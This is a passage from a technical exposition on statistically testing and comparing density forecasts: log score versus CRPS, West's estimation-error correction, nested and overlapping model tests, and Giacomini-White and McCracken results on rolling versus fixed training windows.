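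Diks and colleagues had used the same pair of distributions to measure power. When they scored the forecasts over the whole range of outcomes, one-sided tests at the 5% level favoured the correct density in around 80% of samples of 500 and in nearly all samples of 2,000. The tests needed such large samples because the two densities are so similar. If the data are normal, the normal forecast scores only 0.025 nats per observation higher on average, and the score difference has a standard deviation of 0.21. The sample-size formula from the worked example, with 1.645 in place of 1.96, gives a power of about 85% at n = 500, close to the simulated figure.

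Real forecasts are rarely exactly right. Lerch and colleagues cite a result that the likelihood ratio test loses little power when the errors in the two densities, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, are small. But if both forecasts are far from the truth, the Neyman-Pearson lemma is no reason to prefer the log score.

### Only the density at the outcome counts

The log score uses only each forecast's density at the value that occurred, a property called locality. José Bernardo proved in 1979 that the log score is the only differentiable proper score with this property, apart from changes of scale and added terms that are the same for every forecast.

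Waghmare and Ziegel give a short proof, and a simpler sketch shows the idea. Suppose the score is some function s of f(y). The expected score is ∫ p(y) s(f(y)) dy, and propriety requires it to be largest at f = p. At that point, moving a little density from one value of y to another must bring no gain, so p(y) × s′(p(y)) must be the same for every y. For this to hold for every possible p, s′(x) must equal c/x for some constant c, and s(x) is then c log x plus a constant. (The argument fails if there are only two possible outcomes, because the probability of one determines the probability of the other and every score is local.)

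Ehm and Gneiting (2011) use a broader definition, under which a local score may also depend on the density very close to the outcome. The Hyvärinen score, which uses the slope and curvature of the density, counts as local under this definition. Multiplying a density by a constant leaves that score unchanged, so it works even for models whose normalizing constant is too hard to compute.

Because d_t depends only on the ratio of two densities at one point, a one-to-one change of scale does not affect it. If z = g(y) for some smooth increasing function g, a forecast's density for z is its density for y divided by the Jacobian, g′(y). Both log scores therefore fall by log g′(y), which cancels in the difference. A researcher comparing two density forecasts of a share price will get the same d_t, and the same test statistic, from the price as from its logarithm.

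People disagree about whether locality is desirable. It seems fair to judge forecasters on the probability they gave to what happened, not on how they divided the rest among other outcomes. But a local score gives no credit for probability placed close to the actual outcome. Suppose two forecasts of tomorrow's temperature each give a 10% chance to 20 degrees. One splits the remaining 90% equally between 19 and 21 degrees, and the other splits it equally between 5 and 35. If the temperature turns out to be 20, both score log 0.1 = −2.30, although most people would call the first forecast much better.

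### The continuous ranked probability score

The main alternative for numerical outcomes is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It compares the forecast's cumulative distribution F, where F(x) is the forecast probability of a value no greater than x, with a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

The CRPS is a penalty, so smaller is better. Like the log score, it is strictly proper (for distributions with a finite mean). If a forecast names a single value with certainty, the CRPS is the absolute error. The two temperature forecasts have penalties of 0.405 and 6.075 degrees, a fifteenfold difference.

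The CRPS does not require a density. If X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, it also equals

E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

which one can estimate from a sample of draws. Waghmare and Ziegel note that this suits weather forecasting, where centres run a physical model many times from slightly different starting conditions and issue the collection of results. To compute a log score from such a collection, one first has to turn it into a density, and the score then also measures the quality of that conversion. Lerch and colleagues faced this problem with simulated forecasts of the US economy. They scored a normal density with the same mean and variance as the simulated values, which discards everything else about the forecast's shape.

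The CRPS is also less sensitive to outliers. However extreme the outcome, the difference between two forecasts' penalties cannot exceed twice the area between their cumulative distributions. For our forecasts A and B, A can do worse than B by at most 0.56, whereas on the log score an outcome of 6 would make A worse by 12.8 nats. On the eight observations from the worked example, the mean CRPS difference favours A by 0.055 with a standard error of 0.062, so the test statistic is 0.88, compared with 1.12 for the log score. The outcome of 2.1 accounts for 51% of the squared deviations instead of 65%. The statistic is smaller even though this outcome has less influence, because the CRPS also shrinks the differences that favour A.

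Testing with the CRPS instead of the log score can help when the data have heavy tails. In another of Lerch and colleagues' simulations, the true distribution was normal below zero but followed a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom above it. They compared a standard normal forecast with an equal mixture of the normal and the truth, which is the better forecast under any proper score. With 100 observations, the CRPS test correctly favoured the mixture more often than the log-score test did. Here the log-score difference grows like half the square of the outcome. Because the true distribution has an infinite fourth moment, this difference has infinite variance, and the normal approximation fails even in large samples.

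A drawback of the CRPS is that it is in the units of the outcome, so periods of high volatility dominate the average. In the earlier example, where forecast A always uses the correct current standard deviation σ_t and forecast B doubles it, the log-score difference did not depend on σ_t, but the CRPS difference is proportional to it. If σ_t drifts, the CRPS difference is not stationary, and Diebold's argument that shared volatility cancels no longer applies.

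Taking logarithms of the outcome can reverse the result of a CRPS comparison, although changing its units does not affect the test statistic, because it multiplies all the score differences by the same constant. Suppose one forecaster is certain that a price will be 50, another is certain that it will be 160, and it turns out to be 100. The first has the smaller error in the price (50 against 60), but the second has the smaller error in the log price (0.47 against 0.69).

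### When the two scores disagree

The log score and the CRPS are both proper, so the true density has the best expected score under each. The log score measures a forecast's distance from the truth by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, while the CRPS uses the squared difference between the forecast and true cumulative distributions, integrated over all values. The two scores can therefore rank two wrong forecasts differently.

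Forecasts A and B provide an example. If the data are normal with mean 0 and variance v, the expected penalty of a normal forecast with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is

√(2/π) × √(σ² + v) − σ/√π.

The two forecasts tie on the log score when v is 1.848 and on the CRPS when v is 2.125. Between these values, B is better on the log score and A is better on the CRPS. When v is 2, for example, B's expected log score is better by 0.057 nats, but A has the lower expected CRPS, 0.818 against 0.826. More data would not resolve the disagreement, because with enough observations both tests would reject the null hypothesis, in opposite directions. Each result would correctly identify which forecast is closer to the truth under the distance that corresponds to its score.

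The true standard deviation in this case is 1.41, so A's is too small and B's is too large by the same factor, 1.41. The log score favours B, the wider forecast. This is consistent with a theorem in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) that when two densities are wrong in comparable ways, the less informative one gets the better expected log score. Whether this is desirable depends on how the forecast is used. A flood planner may want overconfidence to be penalised heavily, while someone scheduling deliveries may care more about typical errors.

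*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2014) gives conditions under which every proper score ranks two models the same way. Both models must be correct given the information they use, neither may contain estimation error, and one must use all the information the other uses. The better-informed model then ranks higher. In practice at least one of these conditions usually fails, and the ranking may then depend on the score.

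Such a reversal occurs in Lerch and colleagues' forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. For the current quarter, a simple autoregression did better than a four-variable model with changing volatility on the CRPS (0.330 against 0.359) but worse on the log score (1.044 against 0.997; lower is better on both). They report no test for this pair, so the reversal could be due to chance. They describe the performance of their four models as consistent across the two scores, and the same model does come first on both. But for growth four quarters ahead, the log score separated the best model from the simple autoregression less clearly, with a p-value of 0.37 compared with no more than 0.06 for the CRPS.

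Patton advises telling forecasters in advance which single score will decide the comparison, so that they can aim for it when they choose and fit their models. Fixing the score beforehand also prevents a researcher from computing both statistics and reporting the larger one, which would reject a true null hypothesis more than 5% of the time.

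## Testing models at their limiting parameters

The Diebold-Mariano test takes the two densities as given, but a researcher who fits two models often wants to answer a question about the models themselves, such as whether unemployment helps to predict inflation or whether anything predicts changes in exchange rates. For such questions, it hardly matters whether a coefficient was estimated from 100 quarters of data or 1,000, so the researcher would like to correct for the noise in the estimate.

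West (1996), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability*, worked out how to do so. The null hypothesis concerns the models at their pseudo-true parameters, the values to which their estimates converge as the training sample grows:

E[log f_A(y_t; θ_A*) − log f_B(y_t; θ_B*)] = 0.

Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, describe this as asking how accurate the forecasts would be if we knew the parameters. (Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, instead test the forecasts with their estimation error left in.)

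A misspecified model still has pseudo-true parameters, but their values depend on the estimation method. Suppose the outcomes follow a Laplace distribution with mean 0, mean absolute value 1 and variance 2. This distribution has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal. Forecast A is a normal density with mean 0. If the forecaster estimates its standard deviation by maximum likelihood, the estimate converges to √2 ≈ 1.414. A forecaster who distrusts extreme values might instead multiply the mean absolute value by 1.253, which gives the standard deviation when the data are normal. Here that estimate converges to 1.253.

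### What estimation error adds to the variance

Forecasters update their estimates in different ways. Under the fixed scheme they estimate the parameters once, from the R training observations. Under the rolling scheme they re-estimate before each forecast from the latest R observations, and under the recursive scheme from everything observed so far. Let θ̂_t contain both models' estimates for forecasting observation t, and let d_t* be the score difference at the pseudo-true parameters. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

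√n × (mean(d) − E[d_t*]) ≈ (1/√n) Σ (d_t* − E[d_t*]) + G × (1/√n) Σ (θ̂_t − θ*),

where G is the expected gradient of the score difference, the rate at which A's expected lead changes as the parameters move away from θ*.

The first sum appears in the ordinary Diebold-Mariano test. The second is easiest to understand under the fixed scheme, where every forecast contains the same estimation error, so scoring more observations does not average it out. If the estimates have variance V/R, the second term has variance (n/R) × GVG′, which is negligible only if the held-out sample is much smaller than the training sample. Clark and McCracken found published studies with n/R from 0.05 to 10.

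In the Laplace example, let A use the estimate based on absolute values and let B be a normal density with its standard deviation fixed at 1.613. At the pseudo-true parameters, A is too narrow and B is too wide, but their expected log scores are equal, so the null hypothesis is true. The score difference has a variance of 0.318. G is positive, at 0.218, because a slightly wider A would score better, and GVG′ is 0.075. With n = R, the correct variance is 23% larger than the variance the ordinary test uses, so a nominal 5% test rejects about 8% of the time in large samples. With n = 3R, it rejects about 13% of the time.

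For the other schemes West's formula has a further term. Let C be the long-run covariance between d_t* and observation t's contribution to the estimation error, multiplied by G. The variance of the left-hand side is then

ω² + 2λ₁C + λ₂GVG′,

with weights that depend on r = n/R:

| Scheme | λ₁ | λ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | r |
| Rolling, r ≤ 1 | r/2 | r − r²/3 |
| Rolling, r > 1 | 1 − 1/(2r) | 1 − 1/(3r) |
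| Recursive | 1 − ln(1 + r)/r | 2 × (1 − ln(1 + r)/r) |

All the weights approach zero as r does. The covariance appears because the rolling and recursive schemes use an observation first to score a forecast and then to estimate the parameters for later ones. This covariance can make the correct variance smaller than the ordinary one. In the example, a large outcome lowers A's log likelihood when it occurs but improves A's later forecasts by widening them. With the recursive scheme and n = 3R, the correct standard error is 11% smaller than the ordinary one.

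### Fitting and scoring by the same rule

Most people who use the log score can skip this correction, because maximum likelihood estimates converge to the parameters that maximize the expected log score. The gradient there is zero, so G = 0 and both extra terms disappear, whatever the ratio of n to R. In the example, the derivative of A's expected log score with respect to its standard deviation σ is −1/σ + 2/σ³, which is 0.218 at σ = 1.253 and zero at σ = √2, the maximum likelihood limit.

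The argument holds for any smooth score, provided the researcher fits and evaluates the models with the same one. A researcher who fits by maximum likelihood and then compares CRPS values generally needs West's correction. The exception is a correctly specified model, because the true parameters are best under both scores.

Statistical agencies revise output and inflation figures for years after first publishing them, so a forecaster may fit a model to one version of the data and score it on another. Clark and McCracken report that estimation error then matters again, even if the forecaster uses the same loss function for fitting and scoring, unless the revisions are pure news, meaning that nobody could have predicted them from the first figures.

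A zero gradient removes only the first-order effect of estimation error. To second order, estimated parameters still score worse on average than the best ones, by about 1/(2R) nats per observation for each parameter in a correctly specified model. This is negligible for a few parameters and a large R. But suppose A has ten more parameters than B, R and n are both 200, the score difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the researcher estimates the parameters once. A's expected score is then 0.025 nats per observation lower relative to B's, which is 0.7 standard errors, and a nominal 5% test will reject a true null hypothesis about 11% of the time, nearly always in favour of B. Anatolyev let the number of predictors grow with the sample and found that the normal limit can then have a bias that is absent from the theory for a few predictors.

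### When one model contains the other

West's result also requires the variance to be positive, which rules out some of the comparisons economists most want to make. For example, the obvious way to test whether unemployment helps predict inflation is to compare a model that includes unemployment with the same model without it. These models are nested, because the smaller is the larger with one coefficient fixed at zero. If unemployment doesn't help, the pseudo-true value of its coefficient is zero and the two densities coincide, so d_t* is zero for every observation and has zero variance.

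The estimated models still differ slightly, so the test statistic exists, but its numerator and denominator both shrink towards zero. A small example shows what becomes of the ratio. Let the outcomes be independent and standard normal. Forecast B is the standard normal density with nothing to estimate. Forecast A has the same standard deviation, but its mean is m, the average of the R training observations. The score difference is

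d_t = m × y_t − m²/2,

with a standard deviation of about |m|. Dividing the mean difference by |m|/√n gives

DM ≈ ±√n × mean(y) − √n × |m|/2,

where the sign is that of m. The first part is standard normal. Since m has standard deviation 1/√R, the statistic behaves like

Z₁ − ½ × √(n/R) × |Z₂|,

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. The second part never favours the larger model. It disappears if n/R goes to zero, and otherwise the statistic is neither centred on zero nor normal.

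The test is one-sided here because the larger model cannot be worse than the smaller one at the pseudo-true parameters. A nominal 5% test using the normal critical value rejects a true null hypothesis 2.5% of the time when n = R and 1.5% of the time when n = 4R. The same bias against the larger model makes it harder to detect an extra variable that really helps. When n = R, the larger model has the lower average log score in 65% of samples with one useless parameter and in 93% with ten.

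McCracken (1999), in *Asymptotics for Out of Sample Tests of Causality*, derived the limits for all three schemes and for a general class of losses, including the log likelihood when it serves for both fitting and scoring. For one-step forecasts from a correctly specified model with k extra parameters, estimated recursively, the total score difference Σd_t converges to

∫ s⁻¹ W(s)′ dW(s) − ½ ∫ s⁻² W(s)′W(s) ds,

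with both integrals running from 1/(1 + r) to 1. W is a k-dimensional Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, and represents the accumulated errors in the k estimates. The first integral is the luck of the larger model's noise on each new observation, and averages zero. The second is the cost of that noise, and averages k × ln(1 + r). Under the null hypothesis the larger model is therefore expected to trail by ½k × ln(1 + r) nats in total, or by ½kr under the fixed and rolling schemes. The Diebold-Mariano statistic converges to the same expression divided by the square root of ∫ s⁻² W(s)′W(s) ds.

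### Critical values for nested models

McCracken's limiting distributions depend only on k, r and the estimation scheme, so their critical values can be tabulated. McCracken simulated 5,000 draws from each distribution, approximating the Brownian motions by random walks of 10,000 steps.

These critical values can look strange to anyone used to the normal table. With one extra parameter, recursive estimation and n = 0.4R, a test based on Σd_t rejects at the 5% level if the larger model leads by only 0.649 nats. With 20 extra parameters and n = 50R, the critical value is about −32 nats, so the test can favour the larger model even when that model has clearly predicted worse. Useless parameters would have put it about 39 nats behind, so a smaller deficit is evidence that some of them are useful.

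If the errors have changing variance, or the forecasts are for more than one step ahead, the limits depend on unknown features of the data and tables no longer suffice. For these cases Clark and McCracken use a bootstrap they developed for linear models and squared error. It fits the smaller model to the full sample and keeps the fitted values, then fits the larger model and keeps the residuals. It multiplies each residual by a random standard normal number and adds the result to the smaller model's fitted value, which gives an artificial series for which the null hypothesis is true. Forecasts several steps ahead also require a model of the correlation between residuals. The researcher repeats the whole forecasting exercise on many such series and rejects the null if the real statistic exceeds, say, 95% of the artificial ones. *Reality Checks and Nested Forecast Model Comparisons* (Clark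 and McCracken, 2010) develops a bootstrap of this kind for comparing many nested models at once.

They tested the method on simulated data resembling US inflation, using rolling estimation and a nominal level of 10%. When the larger model added one or three useless predictors, the bootstrap test rejected between 9.4% and 12.6% of the time, while the median rejection rate with normal critical values was 2%. When a single added predictor was useful, with R = 100 and n = 300, the bootstrap test detected it in 97.9% of samples and the normal test in 67.1%.

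Another of their simulations shows why the choice of null hypothesis matters. They gave the added predictors small but real effects, chosen so that the accuracy gained by including them exactly offset the accuracy lost by estimating their coefficients. The two models then forecast equally well in practice, yet the bootstrap test for equality at the pseudo-true parameters rejected in 14% to 51% of samples with one added predictor, and in up to 80% with three. These rejections are correct because the effects are real, but a forecaster who switched to the larger model because of them would not forecast any better.

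### Adjusting for the larger model's noise

Clark and West (2005), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, offer a simpler method for squared errors. Let e_A and e_B be the errors of the larger and the smaller model, and let g be the gap between their point forecasts, A's minus B's. Then

e_B² − e_A² = 2e_B × g − g².

If the extra variables are useless, the smaller model's error is unrelated to the gap, so the first term averages about zero. The second term is the extra error from the larger model's noise. Since g is known, we can add g² back to each difference and then run a one-sided test with the usual t-statistic. In the example with the estimated mean, this leaves ±√n × mean(y), which is exactly standard normal.

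The term left after the adjustment, 2e_B × g, equals 2e_B(e_B − e_A), so the method is equivalent to a test of forecast encompassing, that is, of whether the larger model's forecast could improve on the smaller model's. Clark and McCracken (1999), in *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models*, had already derived the limiting distribution for this test. Under the rolling and recursive schemes the adjusted statistic is only roughly normal. With one extra parameter, recursive estimation and n = R, the 10% critical value is 0.955, against 1.282 for the normal distribution. Clark and West examined 400 sets of such critical values and concluded that a nominal 10% test would reject between 5% and 10% of the time, though they stress that they have no proof. In their 48 sets of one-step simulations the median rejection rate was about 8%, compared with less than 1% without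 the adjustment.

The conclusion can depend on which test is used. When Clark and McCracken asked whether unemployment helps to predict US inflation, none of their tests of equal squared error rejected the null hypothesis, but all of their encompassing tests did.

For the log score, the adjustment carries over if both densities are normal with the same known variance σ², because d_t is then the difference in squared errors divided by 2σ². There does not seem to be a published version for general densities. A natural candidate would add back the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the larger model's density from the smaller model's, which equals g²/(2σ²) in the normal case, but somebody would have to work out its critical values. An alternative is to simulate from the fitted smaller model, which needs no new theory but takes more work and relies on the smaller model being right.

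Other researchers avoid the vanishing variance by changing the comparison. *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (2020) proposes squared-error tests that have normal limits even when the models are nested. *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions* (2025) extends the approach and explains that the two models' errors must come from segments of the held-out sample that do not completely coincide. The drawback is that some observations are no longer paired.

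### Models that may overlap

Two models can also coincide when neither contains the other. Suppose one predicts bond returns from interest rates and the other from industrial production. If neither variable has any predictive power, both models reduce to the same constant forecast and the variance is zero again. Econometricians call such models overlapping. Researchers do not know beforehand whether the models overlap, so they do not know which critical values to use.

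One solution is to test first whether the variance is zero and then choose the critical values accordingly. But the first test can err, and it is least reliable when the models nearly overlap, so that the variance is small without being zero. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, dispense with this step by adding random noise to the statistic:

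[√n × mean(d) + η × (1/√n) Σ e_t] / √(ω̂² + η² × (1/n) Σ e_t²).

The e_t are computer-generated independent standard normal numbers, and η is a small positive weight that shrinks slowly as the samples grow. If the models are distinct, ω̂ stays well above zero and the noise eventually makes no difference. If they overlap, √n × mean(d) and ω̂ shrink faster than η, so the noise dominates both the numerator and the denominator, and the ratio of the noise terms is standard normal. The normal critical values are right in both cases and in those in between.

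A larger η protects better against overlap but reduces the test's power when the models are distinct. Corradi and colleagues give a formula that balances the two. Under this formula, η shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the sixth root of R, so halving η takes about 64 times as much training data.

They tried the method on simulated series with squared-error loss and recursive estimation. Each of two models used a different predictor, and both left out a lag of the outcome that mattered, which made their errors autocorrelated. These are the percentages of 2,500 samples in which nominal 5% tests rejected, with R = 100:

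| True situation | n | Standard test | Test with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both predictors useless (overlapping) | 100 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| | 300 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Both predictors equally useful | 100 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| | 300 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Only one predictor useful | 100 | 94.8 | 77.5 |
| | 300 | 100.0 | 98.8 |

In the top four rows the null hypothesis is true, so the rejection rates should be 5%, and the new test comes closer to that than the standard test in all four. Corradi and colleagues call the loss of power minimal. That is fair for 300 held-out observations but understates the loss for 100, where the new test misses a real difference more than four times as often as the standard test. Part of that gap is because the standard test rejects too often when the models are distinct.

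Because of the added noise, the test result depends on the computer's random numbers if the models overlap, and 5% of researchers analysing identical data would reject the null hypothesis. A researcher who tried 20 sets of random numbers would have a 64% chance of finding at least one rejection, so fixing the random seed in advance is wise. Corradi and colleagues mention a stricter rule that rejects only if the test rejects on each of several independent draws. With three draws, overlapping models would almost never produce a rejection, but the test would also lose power against small differences.

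Their proofs cover losses that depend only on a forecast error, such as squared error. These losses include the log score of a normal density with a fixed variance, but not the log score of a model whose forecast variance changes over time.

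## Testing forecasting methods, and the problem of a single training split

Nobody forecasts with pseudo-true parameters. A central bank or an insurer uses a fitted model with estimation error in it, and Giacomini and White argue that a comparison of forecasts should include that error. Their test is a test of forecasting methods, where a method is a model together with the procedure that estimates it and the data the forecaster chooses for the purpose. The null hypothesis has estimates where West's has their limits:

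E[log f_A(y_t; θ̂_A,t) − log f_B(y_t; θ̂_B,t)] = 0.

The expectation is an average over possible training data as well as over the outcome.

The two hypotheses can favour different models. Suppose one model is correct but has many parameters, while the other is simple and slightly wrong. In a large enough sample, West's test will favour the correct model, which is the right answer for someone who wants to know how the data arise. But someone who must issue a forecast next month, with ten years of data to estimate from, may do better with the simple model.

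### What useless parameters cost

Near its maximum, the expected log score is approximately a quadratic function of the parameters, so an estimate θ̂ costs about

½ (θ̂ − θ*)′ J (θ̂ − θ*)

nats per observation, where J is the curvature of the expected log score at θ*. In a correctly specified model, maximum likelihood estimates from R observations have variance J⁻¹/R. The two matrices cancel, which leaves the familiar average cost of 1/(2R) per parameter, whatever its role in the model. A model with k useless parameters therefore trails the same model without them by about k/(2R) nats per observation.

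For k = 4 and R = 200, the smaller model's advantage is 0.01 nats per held-out observation. West's null hypothesis is true because the two models are identical at the limiting parameters, but Giacomini and White's is false because the smaller model forecasts better with estimated parameters. The difference adds up to only 2 nats over 200 held-out observations, and an ordinary t-test would need more than a thousand observations to detect it reliably.

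Estimation error lowers the expected log score by 1/(2R) per parameter, even when the parameter is useful, so an extra parameter is worth estimating only if knowing its true value would improve the score by more than that. Suppose the outcomes are normal with variance 1 and an unknown mean μ. Forecast A estimates the mean from R observations, and forecast B assumes it is zero. Compared with knowing μ, A's estimation error lowers the expected log score by 1/(2R) nats and B's assumption lowers it by μ²/2. The two forecasts therefore tie when the size of μ is 1/√R, which is 0.2 for R = 25 and 0.1 for R = 100. If μ is 0.15, B is better with 25 observations and A is better with 100. Under this null hypothesis, which model is better depends on how much data is used to fit them.

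### A rolling window of fixed length

Testing how a method performs with R training observations requires many forecasts, each made from R training observations. Giacomini and White get them from the rolling scheme, which refits both models to the latest R observations before each forecast. In their theory, the number of forecasts n goes to infinity while R stays fixed, so the estimation error doesn't shrink to zero.

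This is why the normal limit survives for nested models. Take the example with true mean zero, in which B is the standard normal density and A centres its density on m_t, the average of the latest R outcomes. The score difference is

d_t = m_t × y_t − m_t²/2,

with an expected value of −1/(2R). In West's theory R grows, m_t shrinks to zero and the variance of d_t disappears. With R fixed, the variance stays at about 1/R. Writing out the averages and collecting terms (and ignoring the two ends of the sample) gives

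Σ d_t ≈ Σ_t Σ_l (l/R²) × y_t × y_{t−l} − (1/(2R)) Σ y_t²,

where l runs from 1 to R. No product here involves outcomes more than R steps apart. The dependence therefore ends after R steps, and a central limit theorem applies once n is much larger than R.

Giacomini and White also do not assume stationarity. They require the dependence between observations to fade as the time between them grows, and they rule out random walks, but they allow the distribution of the data to change over time. In their working paper they argue that it surely does, because statistical agencies redefine what they measure and lose experienced staff, and laws and technology change the economy. Old observations may then make forecasts worse, so a forecaster might choose a short training window even if a longer one were available. They treat the length of the window as part of the method under test, whereas in West's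 framework the division between training and held-out data is arbitrary.

Clark and McCracken say the theory's main weakness is that it excludes the recursive scheme, in which the training sample keeps growing. Under that scheme, the estimation error vanishes and the difficulties with nested models return. Many forecasters use all the data they have, and a test with a 100-observation window does not directly measure how their method will perform with 400.

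Rolling estimation also makes the score differences autocorrelated, even for one-step forecasts. As McCracken (2019) points out in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Some Simulation Evidence*, the autocorrelation extends over R − 1 lags, because each outcome is first used to score a forecast and then enters the next R estimates. In the example above, the autocorrelation is negative on balance, so the long-run variance is smaller than the ordinary variance. It is the sum of the squares of the weights l/R², or about 1/(3R), which is a third of the ordinary variance. The simple standard error s/√n is then 73% too large, and the test rejects too rarely.

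This may explain a puzzle in Clark and McCracken's simulations of two models that forecast equally well in practice. With normal critical values, the median rejection rate of a one-sided 10% test was 7% with one extra predictor and 8% with three. Contrary to what they expected from the theory, the rate tended to fall as n grew relative to R. With R = 100 and one extra predictor, it was still only 5.2% at n = 2,000. When the extra predictors improve the forecasts just enough to offset the error from estimating their coefficients, the long-run variance is about two thirds of the ordinary one, and a nominal 10% test based on s/√n would reject 5.8% of the time in the limit.

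### Predicting which forecast will do better

Giacomini and White also propose a stronger null hypothesis, that nothing known today helps to predict which forecast will score better tomorrow:

E[d_{t+1} | information at t] = 0.

To test it, the researcher picks q variables x_t that are known at time t, such as a constant, the latest score difference or an indicator of the business cycle. If the hypothesis is true, each product x_t × d_{t+1} has mean zero. Let Z be the vector of the average products and Ω̂ the average of x_t x_t′ × d²_{t+1}. For one-step forecasts the statistic is

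n × Z′ Ω̂⁻¹ Z,

which has a chi-squared limit with q degrees of freedom. If x_t is only a constant, this is the square of the simple Diebold-Mariano statistic with the root mean square in place of s. No correction for autocorrelation is necessary, because an autocorrelated score difference would be predictable and the null hypothesis excludes that. The choice of x_t matters. A test that omits the relevant variable may have no power, and a test with many irrelevant ones has less.

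After rejecting the null hypothesis, the researcher regresses the past score differences on x_t, uses the latest x_t to predict the next difference, and chooses the forecast with the higher predicted score. In the earlier business-cycle example, using A in expansions and B in recessions would gain 0.04 nats per quarter over using either throughout.

Giacomini and White applied the test to monthly US data, with 146 series available as predictors. They compared three ways to handle that many predictors: selecting them sequentially, condensing them into a few indexes, and keeping them all but shrinking their coefficients by Bayesian methods. For four price indexes, the test did not distinguish any of the three from a simple autoregression. For four measures of real activity, shrinkage appeared best, while sequential selection often forecast worse than naive benchmarks.

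The trouble with the conditional hypothesis is that it is almost never true. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, examine what it requires under squared error, and their result carries over to log scores if both densities are normal with the same variance σ². Let a and b be the two forecast means. Then

d_{t+1} = (a − b) × (y_{t+1} − (a + b)/2) / σ²,

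and since a and b are known at time t, the expected value is zero only if a = b or the conditional mean of the outcome is exactly halfway between them. This has to hold in every period. If the two forecasts contain estimation error, the outcome itself would have to depend on that error.

McCracken (December 2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Existence, Size, and Power*, gives the example of two investment banks that forecast inflation. The hypothesis of equal conditional predictive ability is true only if expected inflation equals the average of their two forecasts every month. If the first bank is also conditionally tied with a third, the second and third banks must always issue identical forecasts. McCracken did construct a case with estimated parameters in which the hypothesis holds. One forecast is always zero, the other is the average of the latest R outcomes, and the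 data follow an autoregression with R coefficients, each equal to 1/(2R). The data-generating process therefore has to match the forecaster's choice of window length, R.

A hypothesis that is nearly always false can still be worth testing if the test is good at detecting how it fails, but McCracken found that the test had little power. When the forecaster's window differed from the one built into the data, rejection rates were generally well below 25% with 175 or fewer held-out observations and ranged from about 10% to 80% with 1,000. Failing to reject is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts are equally good in all conditions.

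Zhu and Timmermann stress that their objection does not apply to the unconditional hypothesis, which requires the two forecasts to be equally accurate only on average. Most researchers test this unconditional hypothesis, and the rest of this section is about it.

### Log scores and US inflation

Amisano and Giacomini (2007), in *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests*, used this theory to build a test for density forecasts. The test compares weighted averages of the log scores, and with equal weights it is a t-test on the mean of d_t. Giacomini's earlier version, *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests: Asymptotic and Bootstrap Methods*, covered only non-nested parametric models. It compared volatility models of daily S&P 500 returns that differed in their assumed distributions. The later test also allows nested models and Bayesian or nonparametric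 estimation, as long as the forecaster estimates the models over a rolling window.

Amisano and Giacomini used it to compare density forecasts of US inflation, with data from 1958 to 2004. Both models were Phillips curves, equations that relate inflation to unemployment or another measure of slack in the economy. The coefficients are constant in the linear version, while in the Markov-switching version they change between a small number of regimes with fixed transition probabilities. The forecaster has to infer the regime from the data, so the predictive density is a mixture of the densities for the different regimes and can be skewed or fat-tailed even if each component is normal. Amisano and Giacomini estimated each model by maximum likelihood and by Bayesian methods, and concluded that the Markov-switching model estimated by maximum likelihood gave the best density forecasts.

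This comparison would be awkward at the limiting parameters. The linear model is a special case of the switching model, the case where all regimes have the same coefficients. If the linear model is correct, the variance of the score difference is zero in the limit, and the switching probabilities cannot be estimated because switching has no effect.

As the training sample grows, the influence of the Bayesian prior normally fades, and the Bayesian and maximum likelihood versions of a model converge to the same density. Comparing the estimation methods in that limit would be meaningless, because any difference between them comes from estimating on a limited window of data. The finding in favour of maximum likelihood is therefore specific to the windows and priors in the study, and a better prior might reverse it.

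Four forecasts also make six pairs. If all four were equally good, and their scores had equal variances and equal pairwise correlations, at least one of six separate 5% tests would reject about 20% of the time.

### One training set, one validation set

A more common design, called the fixed scheme, is to fit each model once on one training set and score both on one validation set. Giacomini and White believed that their normal limit covered this scheme, but *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020) gives a counterexample in which the null hypothesis is true and the statistic still goes to plus or minus infinity with probability 1.

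McCracken's 2019 paper contains the algebra for such a case. It uses the tie described earlier, in which the true mean is 1/√R, forecast A estimates it from R observations, and B assumes it is zero. McCracken works with squared errors, which are twice the log-score differences here. Let m be A's estimate, e the error in that estimate and ε_t the deviation of outcome t from its true mean. Then

d_t = m × ε_t + ½ × (1/R − e²).

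Averaging over more held-out observations shrinks the first term toward zero. The second term depends only on the error from the training set, so it is the same for every held-out observation. Its expected value is zero because e² averages 1/R over all possible training sets, but for any one training set it is nonzero. The average difference therefore does not shrink to zero, while its standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the test statistic grows in magnitude without limit as n increases.

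The training set has the same effect as the coin toss in the earlier counterexample to Diebold's assumption. The score differences are covariance stationary, but their autocovariance is 1/(2R²) at every lag, so they never become independent. Giacomini and White's proof relied on a lemma that a function of finitely many neighbouring values of a mixing series is itself mixing. The lemma applies with a rolling window, where each score difference depends only on neighbouring values, but not with a single training set, which is further in the past with each new forecast.

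McCracken simulated the two schemes with R = 25, 5,000 samples for each entry and a nominal level of 5%. The null hypothesis is true throughout:

| Held-out observations | Rejections, one training set | Rejections, rolling window |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15% | 7% |
| 75 | 24% | 5% |
| 125 | 33% | 5% |
| 175 | 39% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 3% |

More held-out data make the first test worse. A larger training set delays the problem but does not remove it. With R = 175, the rejection rate still rose from 9% at n = 25 to 34% at n = 1,000.

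### Two fits of the same method

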